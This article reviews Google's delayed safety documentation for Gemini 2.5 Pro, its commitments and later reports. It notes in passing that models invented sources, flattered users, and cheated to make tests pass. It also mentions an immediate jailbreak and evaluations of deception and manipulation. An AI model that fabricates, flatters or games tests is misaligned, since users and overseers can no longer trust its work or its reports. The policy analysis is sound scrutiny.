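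By the time of *AI #114*, Mowshowitz valued Gemini most for being trustworthy. He called o3 a liar, GPT-4o an absurd sycophant, and Claude 3.7 a cheater that would do whatever it took to make a program's tests pass. Gemini was none of these, he wrote, but o3 was still "more directly useful more often", even though it made things up. For example, when a user named Irvin McCullough asked o3 about the system for intelligence whistleblowers, it cited a memo he had never written and gave a committee staffer's off-record email as the source. Mowshowitz thought he was good at handling such inventions, and said that if he were worried he would have Gemini or Claude check o3's work.

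Gemini's good behavior was relative. It also made things up, including the false lemma and the watchmaker's astrophysicists, though Mowshowitz had no comparable volume of complaints about them. One reader doubted that Gemini was free of flattery, because it praised his writing more than people ever did. Another agreed that it still flattered, but less than its rivals, and said its criticisms were more useful than those of Claude or GPT-4o.

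In late May the journalist Timothy B. Lee ranked o3 first on problems he had devised, with Gemini 2.5 Pro a close second (Lee 2025, *I spent time testing Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, and o3*). Gemini had led for about three weeks by Mowshowitz's measure of usefulness, and for longer among Arena voters.

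## The missing model card and Google's promises

Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025, 22 days after it made the model available to the public. Until then, the public could not read how Google had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

Mowshowitz objected that nobody could tell whether the model was safe. Other critics objected that Google had broken its promise to governments to publish safety information. These complaints are separate because whether a model is dangerous doesn't depend on what its developer promised to publish.

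### What Google had promised

Within days of the release, Shakeel Hashim argued in his newsletter, Transformer, that Google had broken its word. He called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety".

Mowshowitz relied on two sets of commitments. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", meaning "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The reports were supposed to cover safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to disclose them, and the results of adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In Seoul in May 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, pledging to "publicly report model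 or system capabilities", along with limitations and suitable uses, and to "provide public transparency" about its risk assessments. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, add a third, a G7 code of conduct from October 2023 with similar wording.

All these promises were voluntary, but Google did not deny making them. It also could not easily deny that they covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. The word "overall" leaves a little room to argue otherwise, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better at fixing software and o1-pro was better at the Connections puzzle. But Google was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as its "most intelligent model" and said that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

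The Seoul commitments allow a company to withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, though it should still share the details with its home government. This exception could justify leaving the details of a bioweapons test out of a report, but it is a poor reason for publishing no report at all.

Hashim's argument is weakest on timing, because none of the passages he quoted sets a deadline. Google told Fortune on 2 April that its documents were "forthcoming", and if a report three weeks late still counts, Google was late but did not break its promise. However, the White House wording ties the reports to public releases, and a safety report is much less useful to people who have already been using the model for weeks.

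### Whether an experimental release counts

According to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Google also relied on 2.5 Pro's "experimental" label and planned to publish the card later. This makes some sense, since a trial model may change within a week and a full report on it could soon be out of date.

But a trial can be much smaller. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Gemini 2.5 Pro was open to far more people, which is why Mowshowitz rejected the excuse. The passages Hashim quoted from the White House commitments make no exception for unfinished models.

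Google's treatment of its other models also undermines the defence. Gemini 2.0 Flash had been generally available since 5 February, but TechCrunch found on 3 April that it had no card either. The card in Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, is dated 15 April. Gemini 2.0 Pro has no card on the list because, according to a footnote, Google released it only as an experimental model. Under this rule, Google can release and withdraw a model without publishing any safety document. TechCrunch pointed out that Google had been among the first to propose model cards, in 2019.

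The label had little to do with the model itself. Google's April card describes "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". In a footnote to the May version, Google explained that this was the model it by then called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". So the model Google documented in April was the one people could use in March.

Google also said that it had tested the model. A spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that this included "assurance evaluations", which Google assigns to staff outside the team that develops the model. But Google had promised to publish, and even good testing doesn't fulfil that promise. The spokesperson also didn't answer when asked whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had examined the model. At Seoul, companies had promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in their risk assessments.

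After releasing the card, Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The best argument for that reply is the lack of a deadline, and the "experimental" label is a much weaker one. Whether or not Google broke the letter of the commitments, for three weeks it did not do what it had led governments to expect. The charge is weaker for 2.0 Flash, because the White House commitments probably did not cover a small model that did not beat the industry's best.

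### Not knowing

Mowshowitz quoted Hashim's suggestion that the release was a "straightforward violation" of the Seoul commitments but did not develop it. He was more interested in an exchange between two other critics. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wrote that the lack of documents for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 "isn't concerning now" but was a bad norm as models became more capable. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, thought it was already concerning.

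Woodside used Anthropic's biology tests as an example. By his account, Anthropic had measured an "uplift" of 2.1, meaning people did 2.1 times as well with the model's help as without it, and considered anything below 2.8 acceptable. A model that gave a third more uplift would reach that limit. Woodside wrote that if Google had a similar limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro might already be over it, but that "we don't know" whether it is.

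He presented this as a hypothetical. A model that leads in mathematics or code doesn't necessarily give a third more help with biology, and Google does not define its danger levels by such a ratio. But anyone worried about Anthropic's model could look up the figure and argue about the limit, which was impossible for Google's model because there was no figure.

Mowshowitz agreed with Woodside and wrote, "I don't know if it's a problem now, and that's the problem." He also reported that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, got past the model's safeguards immediately. If anyone can get around a model's refusals, its capabilities matter more, and only tests can show what they are.

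Wildeford had no more information than Woodside did. The best reason for his calm was that OpenAI and Anthropic had tested and released models of similar ability, so a slightly better one was unlikely to be suddenly dangerous. That was sensible in March 2025, but it meant judging Google's model by its rivals' disclosures, which would become less informative the further Google moved ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic had also recently warned that their own models were close to being able to help people build bioweapons.

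Hashim mostly agreed with Mowshowitz on this. He thought the broken promise mattered less than having "no idea" whether Google had done any safety evaluations, because when companies regulate themselves, publication is the only way to check on them. A government institute could examine a model privately instead of the public seeing everything, but in April Google would not say whether any institute had done this, so the public could not rely on that either.

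### Incompetence or policy

Mowshowitz blamed the missing model card on "operational incompetence" rather than malice, and he did not accuse Google of hiding anything. He wrote that the company was against sharing information about its products in general, and cited its poor publicity as evidence. He quoted Kevin Lacker, who opened the Gemini app after the release and found a pop-up about a different feature and nothing about the new model.

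The missing card for 2.0 Flash also looks like neglect, but by April Google was describing a deliberate policy. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, reported that the company publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage and keeps some safety findings for a separate audit. Google may still have carried out that policy carelessly.

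Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them and held back the results until every user had the model. Hashim cited a report in *Wired* that several of Google's product reviewers had quit because they felt the company had not fully addressed their concerns about various launches, though the same report said Google had since added safety staff. In May, Google announced that it was taking extra time to run safety evaluations on Deep Think, a stronger reasoning mode for 2.5 Pro, before a wider release, which suggests that it did care about testing.

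Mowshowitz also argued that silence was bad marketing and therefore bad business, because Google should want people to see the details. The silence troubled at least one customer, a reader of Transformer who had used the model a lot that week and wrote that they would have to work out whether they could ethically continue. But publishing can also bring bad press, as it did for other companies whose system cards revealed worrying abilities. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quoted a year later, saw "really bad incentives" if companies that disclose risks face scrutiny while those that disclose nothing avoid it. If he is right, companies may benefit from staying silent until someone penalises them for it.

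### From six pages to a full report

The April card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), was six pages long and mostly about benchmarks. It listed refusing too often and a "preachy" tone as the model's main safety limitations. It also listed tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Google promised a report on them "soon".

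Bankston called the document "meager" and saw in it a "race to the bottom". Google's plan to publish a full safety report only "once per model family" also worried him. Companies adapt their models for particular jobs, such as coding or cybersecurity, and the adapted versions can behave very differently from the original. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", though it did publish one with o3.

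By 9 May Google had updated the model card with the missing results for the March model. Google's framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. An alert threshold below each level serves as an early warning.

| Area | Main result | Critical level reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | More detailed and accurate answers than Gemini 2.0, but no consistent help with the hardest steps | No |
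| Cybersecurity | Solved 6 of 8 easy, 11 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard challenges | No, but it reached an alert threshold |
| AI research | Averaged 0.73 on a test scored against a good human solution | No |
| Deceptive alignment | Passed 2 of 5 tests of stealth and 2 of 11 of awareness of its situation | No |

The cybersecurity alert concerned the level at which a model makes major attacks at least ten times cheaper. Google thought a revised model might reach that level in the next few months, so it planned to test more often and speed up its precautions.

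These results support Wildeford's guess that the model was not yet dangerous, at least by Google's own tests. They also support Mowshowitz's claim that nobody outside Google could know. For several weeks, the public used the model without knowing that it had set off a warning.

The card also raises doubts about whether testing came before release. Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. This assumes that models improve gradually, so that a test of one model covers the next few. Google says it also tests again after an exceptional jump in ability, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was arguably such a jump. In April, Google wrote that its evaluations took place "prior to release", but in May it dropped those words from the same sentence. The change may be ordinary editing and doesn't prove Bankston's suspicion that Google had not finished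 testing, but the card gives no dates that would settle the question.

Google still reported only its internal tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, though outside testers had also examined the model for them. Only the outside tests included open-ended questions on chemical weapons. Google also gave no uplift figure, so Woodside could not make his comparison even then.

The ordinary safety scores also changed. In April, Google reported that the model broke its rules for answers about images 4.2 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In May, it reported an improvement of 0.8 points for the same model. For text, the reported improvement rose from 3.6 points to 7.0. Google explained that it had improved the tests and that the two sets of numbers were not comparable, but readers cannot check which set is more accurate.

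Google updated the card again on 27 June, three months after the first release, and a longer technical report on the whole family appeared at about the same time. The report described the family's safety record as "robust", and Google again found that 2.5 Pro had reached no critical level.

In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that they wanted Google to define "deployment" as the moment the public gets access to a model, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and disclose who its outside testers were and when they did their work. Meeting these demands would close the gaps that had let Google say it was keeping its promises.

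Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders test its models, adding that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". This answered part of the question Fortune had asked in April, but Google did not say whether the institute had tested the model before its public release.

### Gemini 3 and after

Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day of its release in November 2025, and a separate report on dangerous capabilities the same month. Mowshowitz could no longer complain that the documents were missing, so he turned to their contents. In *Gemini 3*, he called the report "highly frustrating" because Google repeatedly withheld key information or made it hard to understand. He did not think the model posed a frontier safety problem.

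Mowshowitz had specific reasons to be frustrated with Google, which mentioned a laboratory trial of whether Gemini 2.5 helped people with biological work but did not share the results. Google also tested whether Gemini 3 could manipulate people, in a study with 610 participants, and reported odds ratios of about 3.5 compared with flashcards. It did not report how often the flashcards changed people's minds. With a ratio of 3.5, Gemini 3 would have changed about 3.4% of minds if the flashcards changed 1%, and about 78% if they changed half.

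In March he had blamed incompetence, but now he suspected concealment. He wrote that the unpublished figures on how often Gemini manipulates people "must be pretty bad", since Google would otherwise have shared them. This doesn't follow if, as he had said in March, Google dislikes sharing any information. He had better evidence on cybersecurity, where Google did publish numbers. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 6, and in two of them it found a shortcut the designers had not intended. Mowshowitz concluded that Google was understating how much the model could help attackers. He praised the company for testing manipulation at all, since other major laboratories did not treat it as a main risk.

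In February 2026, Google again published no safety results when it released a new version of Deep Think. After correcting its first statement, Google said that its framework did not require a new report, but that it had run extra tests and would share them soon. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz called both the argument and the delay unacceptable. The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month, summarised the dangerous-capability tests without details. He considered that "way better than nothing" but a very poor precedent for a model that might be the best available.

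Google also uses one model's test results in place of testing another. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relied on the results for Gemini 3 Pro because Flash was less capable, which is reasonable when the untested model really is weaker. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* referred readers to an evaluation of the previous model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The same reasoning is less safe when the newer model may be stronger.

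Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, from October 2026, is far more detailed than the April 2025 model card. It runs to more than 90 pages and covers independent outside testing, which the card did not. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced Google's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October, about two weeks after the cybersecurity partners got the model.

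### What the law requires

Hashim concluded from the 2.5 Pro release that only regulation would make companies behave responsibly, and Bankston also called for transparency rules that companies could not avoid. The European Union and California have since adopted such rules, but only California's clearly require a public report.

The EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Google signed the accompanying code of practice, which requires developers of the most capable models to send the EU's AI Office a safety report before putting a model on the market. They must publish a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The reports help with Mowshowitz's worry because someone outside the company can check, but they leave most people as uninformed as before.

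California's Senate Bill 53, which had just passed a committee when Hashim wrote his article, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in them. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and Google's cards for 2.5 Pro don't state how many were used to train it.

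Labeling a model above that limit "experimental" would not be enough to avoid a report. The law counts a model as deployed once a developer makes it available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. To avoid a report for another release like Gemini 2.5 Pro's, Google would have to argue that it was giving the model to paying subscribers mainly as a test.
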